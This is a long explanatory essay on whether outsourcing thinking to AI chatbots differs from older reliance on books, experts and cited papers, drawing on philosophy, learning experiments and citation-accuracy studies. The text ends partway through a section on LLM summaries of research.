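# Is outsourcing thinking to AI new? A comparison with books, papers and online answers

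## The argument that nothing is new, and how to test it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions and write prose or code on request. People who use one in conversation usually call it a chatbot. A common worry is that someone who asks a chatbot for an essay, a summary or a solution skips the thinking that the task used to require. A common reply is that most of this thinking was never theirs. Students took their history from a textbook, programmers pasted code from the web, and scientists cited results they had not checked. Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows:

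1. Before LLMs, most of what people believed and produced already rested on other people's thinking.
2. Relying on an LLM is the same sort of reliance.
3. So LLMs change little.

The blog post *Thoughtsourcing* starts from the premise about the past, that people have always handed thought over to other people and ideas spread because they do. But even if both premises are true, it does not quite follow that nothing is new. A pupil who looks up all ten answers uses the same sort of help as one who looks up one in ten, but gets no practice. The argument must also assume that reliance has not grown enough to matter.

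### What "reliance" covers

"Outsourcing" covers two things that researchers distinguish. One is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading*, a 2016 research review by Risko and Gilbert, defines it as physical action that changes what a task demands of the mind, and gives the everyday example of a smartphone reminder for an appointment. People then have less to remember themselves, and there are signs of this in the brain. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* describes work at University College London in which a brain region that normally reflects future plans was less active once people had set an external reminder.

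Risko said in a 2016 Technology Networks article that similar principles apply to pen and paper, GPS trackers and smartphones. This gives some support to the premise that AI is like earlier tools. But none of the tools he listed could write an argument, and he added that little research had yet addressed the long-term effects of offloading.

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because someone else has the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with beliefs for which he had no evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. In his formula, person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a statement. B's reasons are that A knows the subject and has made the necessary inquiry. Because these reasons add nothing to the case for the statement itself,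 Hardwig argues that a sound chain of appeals to other people must end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig thinks this kind of deference is often the rational course. Nobody has the time, or in many cases the ability, to gather the evidence for everything they believe, and anyone who insisted on doing so would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs. He allows exceptions, such as when an expert is lying or has a stake in the outcome.

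The two kinds of reliance can occur separately. A person who sets herself a reminder does not rely on anyone else's evidence, and a driver can take a mechanic's word about why the car stalls without using a device. Asking a chatbot the same question may involve both kinds.

### Being told and understanding

Hardwig explains how a person can reasonably believe something on another's word, but he leaves open how much that person then understands. He describes someone who learns from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, but doesn't know what "quark" or "fundamental particle" means.

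Philosophers disagree about how far one person can pass understanding to another by telling them something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts being told that the next train arrives at 4:15, which leaves nothing missing from the listener's knowledge, with being told that the moon's gravity causes the tides. The second listener knows the cause but would probably still ask how the pull makes the water rise and fall. On several accounts, understanding takes a grasp of how the parts of a thing depend on one another, and this grasp shows in what a person can do with it. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest, an ability she could not get just from hearing a true statement about engines.

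The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy has the right answer from a reliable source, but no idea how wiring could start a fire. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) discusses this case and argues against the rule many philosophers draw from such examples, that being told something can't give you understanding. Some understanding is easy, the paper argues, either for everybody or for a listener with the right background, and telling can supply it directly. An adult told that faulty wiring caused the fire would probably understand why the house burned down without further explanation.

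So whether people understand an answer depends a good deal on what they already know and what they do with the answer. This is true of answers from books, experts and chatbots, and to this extent the gap between having an answer and understanding it predates AI.

### Original thinking and active thinking

How strong the premise about the past looks depends on what "thinking" means. People think originally when they reach an idea or result they did not get from anyone else, and actively when they work through an idea for themselves, even if others had it first. A student who checks why each step of a textbook proof follows is thinking actively but not originally.

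The premise is plausible for original thinking, even among professional researchers. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of these authors would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper. Teamwork was common in the field. Of 42 articles on particles and fields that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months of 1983, only 5 had a single author. Hardwig concludes that an expert is an expert partly because he so often acts as a layman within his own field. If physicists rely on one another this much, it would be odd to expect more independence from someone reading a popular history of Rome.

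People who relied on others' work could still think actively. No single physicist discovered everything in their paper, but they built equipment, measured tracks and argued over the analysis. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, point out that people who search through links have to find and combine sources themselves, while an LLM gives them the synthesis. The premise is therefore doubtful for active thinking, though not plainly false, since a person can also copy the first search result without reading past the headline.

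People must have thought more actively when using some sources than others, which is a reason to examine the sources one at a time: textbooks and popular history, research papers that people cite without reading, web search and Wikipedia, code copied from the web, homework answers, and mathematical proofs taken on trust.

### Masley's defence of outsourcing, and a reply

Andy Masley's *The lump of cognition fallacy* defends outsourcing on related grounds. The title adapts the economic term "lump of labour fallacy", the mistake of supposing that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for everybody else. Masley, who credits the name to Louis Anslow of the Pessimists Archive, finds the same mistake in the complaint that any thinking a chatbot does leaves its user with less thinking to do. He argues that thinking tends to produce more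 to think about. People who watch a film let others invent the story, music and sets, and come away with more on their minds than if they had shut their eyes and made something up. Standard shop layouts and well-designed doors spare people small decisions and leave their attention free for other things.

Masley also argues that someone who sees no harm in a recipe found through Google should see none in a recipe from a chatbot, and that human research assistants do not make their employers stupid. A reader commenting on Masley's blog recalls that people once complained in the same way about looking things up on the internet.

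This position is narrower than "LLMs change little". Masley says outsourcing thought is bad under five conditions: when the thinking builds tacit knowledge that a person will need later, when it expresses care for someone, when it is a valuable experience in itself, when faking it would be deceptive, and when the problem is extremely important and the helper isn't fully trustworthy. Homework falls under the first condition, so the essay doesn't justify a student handing in a chatbot's answers.

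The argument also proves less than its tone suggests. Although people can think more when a chatbot saves them time, they may spend that time on something else. Masley treats it as obvious that people think no less than their ancestors did, but offers no measurement. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that LLMs differ from maps and search engines because they produce language, and people work out their opinions by revising what they write.

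*Outsourcing thinking*, an essay from January 2026, replies to Masley at length. It accepts that there is no finite pool of thought to drain, and it accepts the five conditions but applies them to far more of life. Masley's example of deceptive faking is a message on a dating app. The essay extends the point to personal communication in general, arguing that changing the phrasing changes the message. It also counts planning a holiday as a valuable experience, and dull, repetitive work as a way of building knowledge. The writer's example of the latter is learning jazz piano, where the ability to improvise came from playing existing tunes over and over until they were familiar.

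The reply then names a second fallacy, that it does not matter what people think about as long as they think about something. A researcher who gives all project administration to a chatbot gains time for research, but may lose the feel for the project needed to make its larger decisions. The reply also rejects Masley's use of the "extended mind", the philosophical thesis that part of a person's thinking takes place in objects such as a phone. Its concerns about personal writing do not apply to what it calls functional text, including computer code, recipes and documentation.

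The two essays agree more in principle than their titles suggest. They mostly disagree about how many activities meet the five conditions, and neither settles this with data. The reply acknowledges that its argument rests partly on values, and Masley relies on examples meant to seem obvious to readers.

### Kind and degree

The claim that dependence on AI is the same sort of dependence as earlier ones is easier to test once "the same sort" is defined. AI dependence differs in degree from an earlier dependence if the mechanism is the same but people use it more often, more easily or for more of the task. It differs in kind if it has a mechanism or a consequence that no earlier source had. Getting a recipe from a chatbot instead of a Google search is, at most, a difference in degree.

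Several writers have proposed differences in kind. One is cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that a person who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it, which lets others keep track of how reliable that person is, and that nobody stakes their reputation on a chatbot's sentence in this way. This matters for Hardwig's chain, which ends with a person who has the evidence. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, credits Hardwig with starting the current discussion of trust in science and finds no adequate account of such trust for research that uses AI. Still, it is hard to show that no earlier source shares a given feature. An anonymous web page, for example, does not put much of anyone's reputation at stake either.

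### What a study has to compare

Many experiments on AI and learning give a chatbot to one group and withhold it from another. What we can learn about novelty from such an experiment depends on what the group without the chatbot uses instead. That group may work with no outside help (an unaided baseline) or use what people used before AI, such as a search engine or a manual (an earlier-source baseline).

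Suppose one group works unaided, another uses web search and a third uses a chatbot, and all three later take the same test. The unaided group averages 70 marks and the chatbot group averages 60. If the search group averages 61, web search alone produces nearly all of the 10-mark loss. If it averages 69, nearly all of the loss appears only with the chatbot. A study without a search group cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot show that the loss is new with AI.

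Researchers usually state such gaps in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, because different tests use different scales. If four students score 50, 50, 70 and 70, the average is 60 and every score is 10 marks away from it, so the SD is 10. On a test with that spread, a fall in a group's average from 60 to 58.1 is a fall of 0.19 SD. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then took an exam without it scored 0.19 SD below students who had practised without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size takes a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 42nd percentile. The gap was 0.01 SD for students who practised with a version instructed not to give direct answers.

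The same paper surveys 14 experiments, all of which compare access to AI with a no-AI control. A no-AI control can still allow other sources. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the "No AI" group could use Google with its AI features switched off, while the ChatGPT group had no search engine. The study therefore compares ChatGPT with an earlier source, although participants in the "No AI" group could choose not to search at all.

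Nataliya Kosmyna's team at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with Google search or with no help, according to Transformer. Comparing the groups can separate what search had already changed from what the chatbot adds, although 54 people is a small sample for three groups.

Studies comparing AI with earlier sources have had mixed results. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, Melumad and Yun found support for their prediction that people risk shallower knowledge from LLM summaries than from web links, even when the core facts are the same. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared a chatbot with a search engine among 194 people learning about debated topics. It found no significant difference in critical reasoning or in how far people expanded their arguments, though a sample of that size could miss a small effect.

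Even a comparison with the right baseline may not show what caused a difference. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, warn that studies comparing one medium with another often change the teaching method along with the technology, which can make the effect impossible to interpret. Melumad and Yun, for instance, attribute the shallower knowledge to the LLM presenting a finished summary, which a printed encyclopaedia also does. So even a real gap between chatbots and search engines may not mean that AI differs in kind from older sources.

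### Two conclusions from one resemblance

Some people who think dependence on AI resembles earlier kinds of dependence conclude that the worry about AI is exaggerated, since nobody was alarmed when people googled recipes. Others conclude that the earlier dependence was already a problem. On memory, *Outsourcing thinking* leans toward the second view. It says the mistaken idea that people no longer need to remember things arrived with smartphones, well before chatbots.

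The resemblance between relying on AI and relying on older sources implies only that the two habits deserve the same verdict, which depends on what the older habit did to people. Hardwig gives a reason to judge deference leniently when the aim is a true belief, because someone who refused to defer would usually believe worse things. This reason does not apply when the aim is to understand something or get better at it. For example, a pupil who copied a strong classmate's homework in 1985 had good reason to trust the answers but missed the practice that the homework was meant to provide.

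## Books, textbooks and popular history

People worried about how books affect readers long before anyone could measure the effects, and writers on AI still quote the old complaints. The best known are Plato's about memory, Kant's about letting other people judge for us, and Schopenhauer's about losing the habit of thinking.

### Memory, deference and the habit of thought

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 360 BC, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, the Egyptian god who invented writing. Theuth presents it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom, but Thamus expects it to harm both. He predicts that learners will rely on written reminders instead of exercising their memories. They will also hear about many things without learning them, and so will seem to know a great deal while knowing almost nothing.

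Socrates then adds his own objection, that writing is like painting. The figures in a painting look alive but stay silent when questioned, and a written speech only repeats the same words. It also reaches those who cannot understand it along with those who can, and its author may not be there to correct a misreading. Socrates prefers words that take root in the learner's soul, where the learner can defend them. He still allows some writing, as a pastime and a store of reminders for old age.

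Kant complains about deference in his 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?" He imagines someone who has a book to understand for him, a spiritual adviser to be his conscience and a doctor to judge his diet, and who reasons, "I need not think, so long as I can pay." Kant blames laziness and cowardice, but he calls this dependence self-incurred only when people have enough understanding and lack the courage to use it. That leaves some room for Hardwig's car owner, who accepts a diagnosis of the carburettor because he cannot make one himself. Kant's example of the doctor suggests, however, that Kant would excuse less deference than Hardwig does.

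Kant sees print as part of the remedy for letting others think for us, even though books are one of his examples of the problem. He thinks the public will slowly enlighten itself if scholars are free to put their criticisms before all its readers.

Schopenhauer is much harder on reading in *Essays of Schopenhauer*, which includes "On Reading and Books" and "Thinking for Oneself", both from 1851. He argues that when we read, someone else does most of the thinking and we repeat it, like a pupil learning to write by tracing the teacher's pencil lines. In his view, someone who reads almost all day and spends the rest of it on mindless amusement slowly loses the ability to think independently, just as a rider who never dismounted would forget how to walk. He believed that many scholars had read themselves stupid in this way.

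He advises reading only when one's own thoughts dry up. He says a truth that someone has worked out is worth a hundred times more than the same truth taken from a book, because it connects with the rest of what that person thinks. But he concedes that people can only think about what they know, so they have to learn something first, and that a scientific thinker must read a great deal and can absorb it. Some 170 years before ChatGPT, he also complains about popular summaries, saying that the public reads new books about the great thinkers and neglects what those thinkers wrote.

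These complaints need different evidence. A memory test after reading would be relevant to Thamus's complaint. Kant's depends on whether people could have judged a matter for themselves, which a memory test cannot measure. To check Schopenhauer's, researchers would have to follow heavy readers for years and see how well they think without a book in front of them.

### How well people understood things before chatbots

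Plato's remark about seeming to know has a modern counterpart in the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they can explain how something works in more detail than they actually can. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
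2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that requires a grasp of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that the first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale and that people then "failed miserably" at explaining. Someone might rate their understanding of a zip 4 out of 7, explain that "the slider pushes the teeth together", and then realise that they don't know why the teeth stay together.

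People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes most people's explanatory understanding as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that professional scientists may not be so different. He argues that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn ways to use the limited understanding available. This fits Hardwig's description of physicists who rely on colleagues for numbers they could not have produced themselves.

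At least part of the fall in ratings may be a general loss of confidence. Researchers long assumed that people lower their rating for a zip because trying to explain it shows them what they do not know about zips. But in three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people who had tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. The poor explanations are therefore better evidence of shallow understanding than the change in ratings.

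This experiment indirectly supports the argument that nothing is new. It shows that two decades before chatbots became popular, people already felt they understood more than they could explain. It doesn't show that books caused this, because it had no comparison group of people who had never read any. Most people's ideas about zips also probably come from using them, not from reading.

### Where Americans get their history

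American adults rely less on popular histories and school textbooks to learn about the past than these debates usually assume. In autumn 2020, the American Historical Association and Fairleigh Dickinson University asked 1,816 people which sources of information about the past they had used since January 2019 ("History, the Past, and Public Culture", American Historical Association, 2021). The most popular source had 1,253 users (69%), and the least popular had 143 (8%).

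The top three were all forms of video, and fictional films and television came second. Museums, nonfiction books and college courses ranked in the middle or lower.

Museums were the most trusted source although they were only moderately popular, and college history professors ranked fourth although few people read their books or took their courses. Fictional films and television ranked near the bottom. Many people watched them despite trusting them little, perhaps because they were entertaining. In the survey, 73% said it is easier to learn about the past when it is presented as entertainment.

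The survey also asked what people think history is. Two-thirds saw it as little more than names, dates and events, whereas historians usually see it as explaining the past. School may have contributed to this view. More than three-quarters said their high school history courses had been more about facts than about asking questions, and 44% said the same of college courses. Respondents who saw history as explanation were twice as likely as the others to be very interested in foreign peoples and places (34% against 17%), though this does not show that either attitude caused the other.

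The survey relied on self-reports and did not test what anyone knew, but it lends some support to the premise that people did little thinking of their own about history. Someone who used to learn about the Tudors from a television drama and now asks a chatbot has not given up much active thinking. She may even do more, since she has to come up with a question. The chatbot compares less well if it replaces a good book.

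### What a book leaves to its reader

Suppose a student wants to know why the Western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century and not in the third, when it also faced invasions, civil wars and plague. Her general history of Rome doesn't address this question directly. First she has to select the relevant parts, perhaps two of its twenty chapters, one on each century. Then she has to follow the later chapter's argument, for instance that losing provinces reduced the state's tax revenue, which left it with fewer soldiers to defend the rest.

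She may then notice that the account is missing something, because the empire also lost control of provinces in the third century but recovered them. To answer her question, she has to apply what both chapters say to a comparison that the author never made. Socrates complained that readers always get the same answer from a text, whatever they ask, which is also why this student has to work out the comparison herself.

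If she asks a chatbot the question, it will probably select the material and make the comparison for her. She can still follow the argument and look for gaps, but she can get an answer without doing either.

Books vary greatly in how much thinking they leave to the reader. A specialist work with long footnotes leaves a lot, while a school textbook presents material already selected and ordered, and a pupil can learn the chapter summary without following the argument that leads to it. Readers can also turn the pages without doing any of this thinking, which is roughly what Schopenhauer accused scholars of doing.

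Some of the work also depends on what the reader remembers. The student noticed the gap only because she knew something about the third century. In *The Memory Paradox*, Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of knowledge has to be in a person's head to be useful. They distinguish knowing something from knowing where to find it. A student can remember that an AI can explain photosynthesis without remembering how plants turn sunlight into energy. In their account, people build mental frameworks by recalling things repeatedly, and they need those frameworks to judge what an AI tells them.

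This is close to what Thamus says about reminders, with neuroscience added. It applies to books as much as to chatbots. Oakley and colleagues trace the problem to habits older than AI, such as looking up facts on a phone and schools' neglect of memorisation. They also say that recalling something does much more for learning than re-reading it, so a book doesn't guarantee the practice they recommend. Their chapter is a review that makes an argument, though, and does not compare what people remember after using a book with what they remember after using a chatbot.

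### Reading with a chatbot

The most relevant school experiment comes from *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, a 2026 journal article by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues at Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research. According to the team's Schools Week article, *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*, more than 400 pupils at seven English secondary schools each studied two short history passages. They had an LLM to help with one passage. For the other, some only took notes, while others took notes and could also use the LLM. Three days later, they took a short test on what they had understood and remembered.

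*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) reports that both ways of taking notes led to better results than using the LLM without notes. Each pupil studied one passage with the LLM alone and one with notes, so the result cannot come from stronger pupils being in the note-taking groups. The test was also delayed, which makes it more informative than one taken straight after reading, when the text might still have been fresh in pupils' minds.

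The study compared the LLM with note-taking, an older study method, and no group simply read the passage. The LLM may have made pupils learn less than they would have from reading alone, made no difference while note-taking helped, or helped a little but less than notes did. In the second and third cases, a pupil who read a textbook without taking notes in 1995 would have done no better than the pupils with the chatbot. Pupils who had both the LLM and notes did well, which suggests that the harm comes from leaving out the notes rather than from having an LLM on the screen. However, as *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* points out, the study did not compare the two note-taking conditions with each other, so it can't show whether adding an LLM to notes helps or harms.

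*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)*, a newer study, tested people's reading comprehension after they lost access to a chatbot. In its reading experiment, 104 people worked through five problems from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test, with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then had to solve three more without it. A control group of 97 had a sidebar with general test-taking tips, so that they would also notice a change between the two stages. The paper presents the result as further support for its findings with fractions, and its title states the overall conclusion.

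General tips do not help anyone understand a particular passage, so this control group is close to an unaided baseline and can't show that any harm is peculiar to AI. A third group given a workbook with the answers at the back might have done just as badly after losing the workbook. Performance on three problems immediately after the help ended is also very different from the gradual decline that Schopenhauer described.

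How AI affects reading also depends on what the software does. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* describes ChatPRCS, a system that writes practice questions about a text for students to answer. It made reading more demanding and improved comprehension. Textbooks have long printed questions at the ends of chapters, so this use of AI resembles a familiar teaching method.

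The timing of chatbot use may also matter. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who says that people write more interesting and original essays if they think about the subject before they use AI. Schopenhauer says something similar about books, that a man who thinks for himself forms his opinions first and consults the authorities afterwards to strengthen them. Frankel also describes follow-up work by Kosmyna's team at MIT, in which volunteers who had already written an essay unaided kept up high brain connectivity when they wrote a second version with ChatGPT. This doesn't show that they learned more, since connectivity measures brain activity and not understanding.

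None of these experiments compares people who take their own question to a book with people who take it to a chatbot. Melumad and Yun come closer, but they compare chatbots with web links. Klopukh (2026), in a master's thesis on study materials made with ChatGPT, writes that little empirical research has examined whether such tools benefit learning at all. The evidence that chatbots do worse than books is therefore thinner than the evidence that they do worse than note-taking or unaided practice.

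### "Plato was wrong about writing"

People often reply to such worries that Plato said the same about writing and was wrong, so people who say it about AI are probably wrong too. Frankel writes that Socrates's fears about writing "seem misplaced", partly because writing things down improves memory, but then turns to evidence that AI may be a real problem.

Even the first half is only partly right. The benefit Frankel mentions comes from the act of writing, whereas Thamus worried about people who rely on what is already written. Some evidence supports that worry. The psychologist Lauren Richmond tells Frankel that people "almost kind of mentally delete" what they have offloaded, so someone who writes a shopping list and leaves it at home is worse off than someone who planned to remember the items. In a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo, volunteers typed a list of words they had to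 memorise, and the researchers secretly added another word to it. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been there all along.

Plato was wrong if he meant that a literate society would be foolish. But Thamus may have been right that writing would weaken memory and wrong about how much this would matter. Few people today can recite an epic poem, and few mind. The benefits of writing were large enough to make up for the loss. Whether the same is true of AI depends on what people lose and what they gain, and we can't learn either from the history of writing.

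Literacy's success also depended on how people used books. Children spend years learning to read, and a reader who wants to understand an argument still has to follow it. A tool that can also follow the argument for the reader may not produce the same results. Some later aids have had drawbacks, too. Frankel cites a 2018 study in which museum visitors remembered objects less well after photographing them. The loss is small and most people would happily accept it, but nobody could have ruled it out by pointing to the success of the alphabet. Calculators, another common example, raise the same problem.

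A long record of false alarms would still be some reason to doubt a new one. But a list of famous false alarms leaves out the warnings that came true and the skills that disappeared without anyone warning about them. To estimate how often such warnings are wrong, one would need to count those too.

AI's critics can't rely much on Plato's warnings about writing, either. One of his objections, that a text can't answer questions, applies less to chatbots than to books, because a chatbot can answer and can change its explanation for a reader who is lost. Socrates might not have been satisfied, since he wanted the learner to be able to defend an idea, and a chatbot that defends it for her leaves her no better able to do so. But a student can use a chatbot's answers to test and correct her own explanation, which is much harder to do with a book.

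The success of literacy refutes Schopenhauer's complaint less than the other old ones, because he was describing people who read almost without a break. A society can benefit greatly from books even if a few of its scholars read too much. How far his complaint applies to chatbots depends on how many people use them that way, and for how much of the day.

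## Research papers cited without being read

Schopenhauer thought that scholars read too much. Studies of citations suggest that many scientists read less than their reference lists imply.

A citation is a written record of epistemic dependence. An author supports a claim by pointing to someone who has the evidence, and a reader who doubts the claim can check the source. Few readers do, just as mathematicians rely on proofs they have not read. But Hardwig's chain works only if someone in it has read the source and reported it correctly.

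### Counting copied misprints

*Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2002) estimates how many scientists read the papers they cite by counting misprints in citations. A famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had about 4,300 citations in the ISI citation database, and 196 of them gave the wrong volume, page number or year. People who mistype a number independently should mostly make different mistakes, but the 196 misprints included only 45 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times.

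Of the 196 misprinted citations, 151 repeated a misprint that had already appeared, which suggests that the citers copied the reference from another paper's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted the other 45 citers, or about 23%, as readers because nothing showed that they had copied. They treat this figure as an upper bound because some of the 45 probably mistyped the reference while copying it.

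This first estimate covers only citations with a misprint. The other 4,100 or so citers may have been more careful, and a correct copy looks the same as a reference taken from the original. To include these citers, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how references spread. In the model, each new citer comes across the paper in someone else's reference list, and then either consults the original or copies the reference. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. Their popular article *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006) reaches the result in a few steps:

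1. The 45 original misprints led to 151 copies, about 3.4 each.
2. People who copy a reference without consulting the original cannot tell whether it is correct, so they should copy correct references just as often.
3. Each reference taken from the original therefore has about 3.4 copies on average. This makes such references 1 in 4.4 of all citations, or 23% again.
4. Step 1 misses the copies in which someone made a new mistake, since these look like original misprints. To allow for them, the article multiplies 45/196 by (4,300 − 196)/(4,300 − 45), which gives 22%.

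A further correction lowers the estimate from 22% to 17%. The higher figure assumes that the share of misprinted citations had already levelled off, but the first citation was presumably correct and misprints needed time to spread. For the number of misprints to grow from zero to 196, more people must have copied the reference. These figures are the basis for the claim that only about 20% of citers read the original. They imply that most people who cited the paper correctly had copied the reference too, and that many of them "were simply lucky", as Muir (2002) wrote in New Scientist's *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*.

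Simkin and Roychowdhury count someone as a reader if they took the reference from the original paper or from a reliable database, even though some of these people may have read only the title.

### Objections to the 20% estimate

Copying a reference does not prove that someone skipped the paper. In CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a post on a Princeton University blog, the writer recalls often reading a paper one day and looking up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury had argued that readers had little reason to copy a reference from another list before the internet, because copying it from the original took no more effort. This assumes that readers still had the paper to hand. A physicist who read a paper in a library in March and wrote her own in September may well have found someone else's reference list easier to get hold of.

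In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously prove that people who copied a citation had not read the paper. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than necessary, and ask their critics for data rather than anecdotes. The request for data is fair, but Occam's razor does not settle much here, because it is not unusual to read a paper and look up its page number later. Some physicists may also have learned the result from a textbook and cited the original paper to give credit.

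Other critics questioned whether the misprints were real. Johannes Stegmann, who worked at a medical library in Berlin, suspected that the database had introduced them. The most common misprint gives the page as 118 instead of 1181. In a mailing-list post also called *Read before you cite!*, Stegmann (2002) reported checking five of the papers that supposedly contained it. Three had printed 1181, so in those cases the error was in the database. Simkin and Roychowdhury then checked 88 supposed misprints against the printed papers and found that 16 were correct citations. This weakens the estimate but does not overturn it. Even if all 78 cases of the most common misprint came from the database, 44 distinct misprints would remain among 118, which gives an estimate of 37%.

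People might also make the same mistake independently, especially one as easy as dropping the last digit of a page number. The first paper put the probability of a chance repeat at 1 in 10,000, which is far too low for a single wrong digit, since there are only 36 ways to get one digit of a four-digit number wrong. The later paper uses a figure of about fifty likely misprints. Each of these would appear by chance only about four times among 196 misprints, but one appeared 78 times. Some scientists also repeated their own or a co-author's misprint, and allowing for them raises the first estimate from 23% to 29%.

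The later paper covers twelve well-known physics papers. The simple ratio of distinct misprints to all misprints ranged from 12% to 58%, and a joint estimate for all twelve was 18%. Simkin and Roychowdhury expected citers to read less famous papers more often, because people more often come across an obscure paper directly, and they estimated 33% for papers in the journal *Physical Review D*. *Who reads and who cites?*, which applies a different model to a large citation database, estimates that about 85% of references are copied. A physicist who had studied citation statistics guessed that nearer 50% of citers read the original, according to *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), in the newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity.

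Surveys don't have to infer reading from misprints, but they depend on people's honesty. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations. Respondents said that 54% of the cited works had little or no influence on them. The most cited papers were two to three times as likely as others to have had a substantial influence, which seems at odds with Simkin and Roychowdhury's view that people read obscure papers more often. Times Higher Education's *Academics cite work ‘they don’t know particularly well’* describes a survey across six fields in which academics said they knew around 40% of the articles they cited only "slightly well" or "not well".

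If academics knew the other 60% reasonably well, the share of citers who read the original is probably well above 20%. But even by the more generous figures, a large minority of citations are to papers the citing author hardly knew. So the premise that people relied on unexamined sources before AI holds up fairly well for scientists, who have more professional reason than most people to check.

### How often papers misstate their sources

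Citing an unread paper may do little harm if the paper supports the claim. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers checked whether cited sources supported the claims attached to them. The studies cover about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any claims with a reference, whether or not they use the source's words. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations were inaccurate.

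They distinguish three sorts of error:

- A major error seriously misrepresents the source. For example, some authors wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Major errors made up 8.0% of quotations.
- A minor error is a slip that does not undermine the claim, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. These made up 7.8%.
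- A secondary quotation cites a paper that merely repeats the finding, such as a review article, instead of the study that produced it. Many of the studies counted this as an error, and it made up 5.3% of quotations in those that reported it.

The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not improve over that time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier meta-analysis by Jergas and Baethge (2015), reported a higher rate of 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from how they counted. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, and many studies give only the number of references. In the newer analysis, Baethge and Jergas assumed 1.56 quotations per reference for these studies, which spreads the same errors over more quotations. When they recalculated the older result this way, they got 17.0%.

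Error rates vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. These rates also don't measure how many authors skipped the source, because someone can read a paper and misunderstand it, or revise a sentence and forget to change the reference. An error doesn't necessarily matter to the paper that contains it, although an earlier study by Baethge rated only 5% of wrong quotations as negligible for the paper's message.

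Copying explains some repeated errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a case in which Cole and Cole, who studied citations, introduced three distortions when quoting a passage from a book by Ortega. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage. Six of them repeated all three distortions, apparently because their authors had copied the passage from Cole and Cole's paper without checking the book.

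### AI summaries of research

Scientists who once relied on a colleague's sentence about a paper can now rely on a chatbot's summary of it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how faithful such summaries are. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten LLMs wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals, and checked them for three changes that broaden a conclusion. The first is dropping a quantity, so that "75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improved". The second is changing the past tense to the present, so that a drug that "reduced" pain in one trial now "reduces" it. The third is turning a finding into a recommendation.

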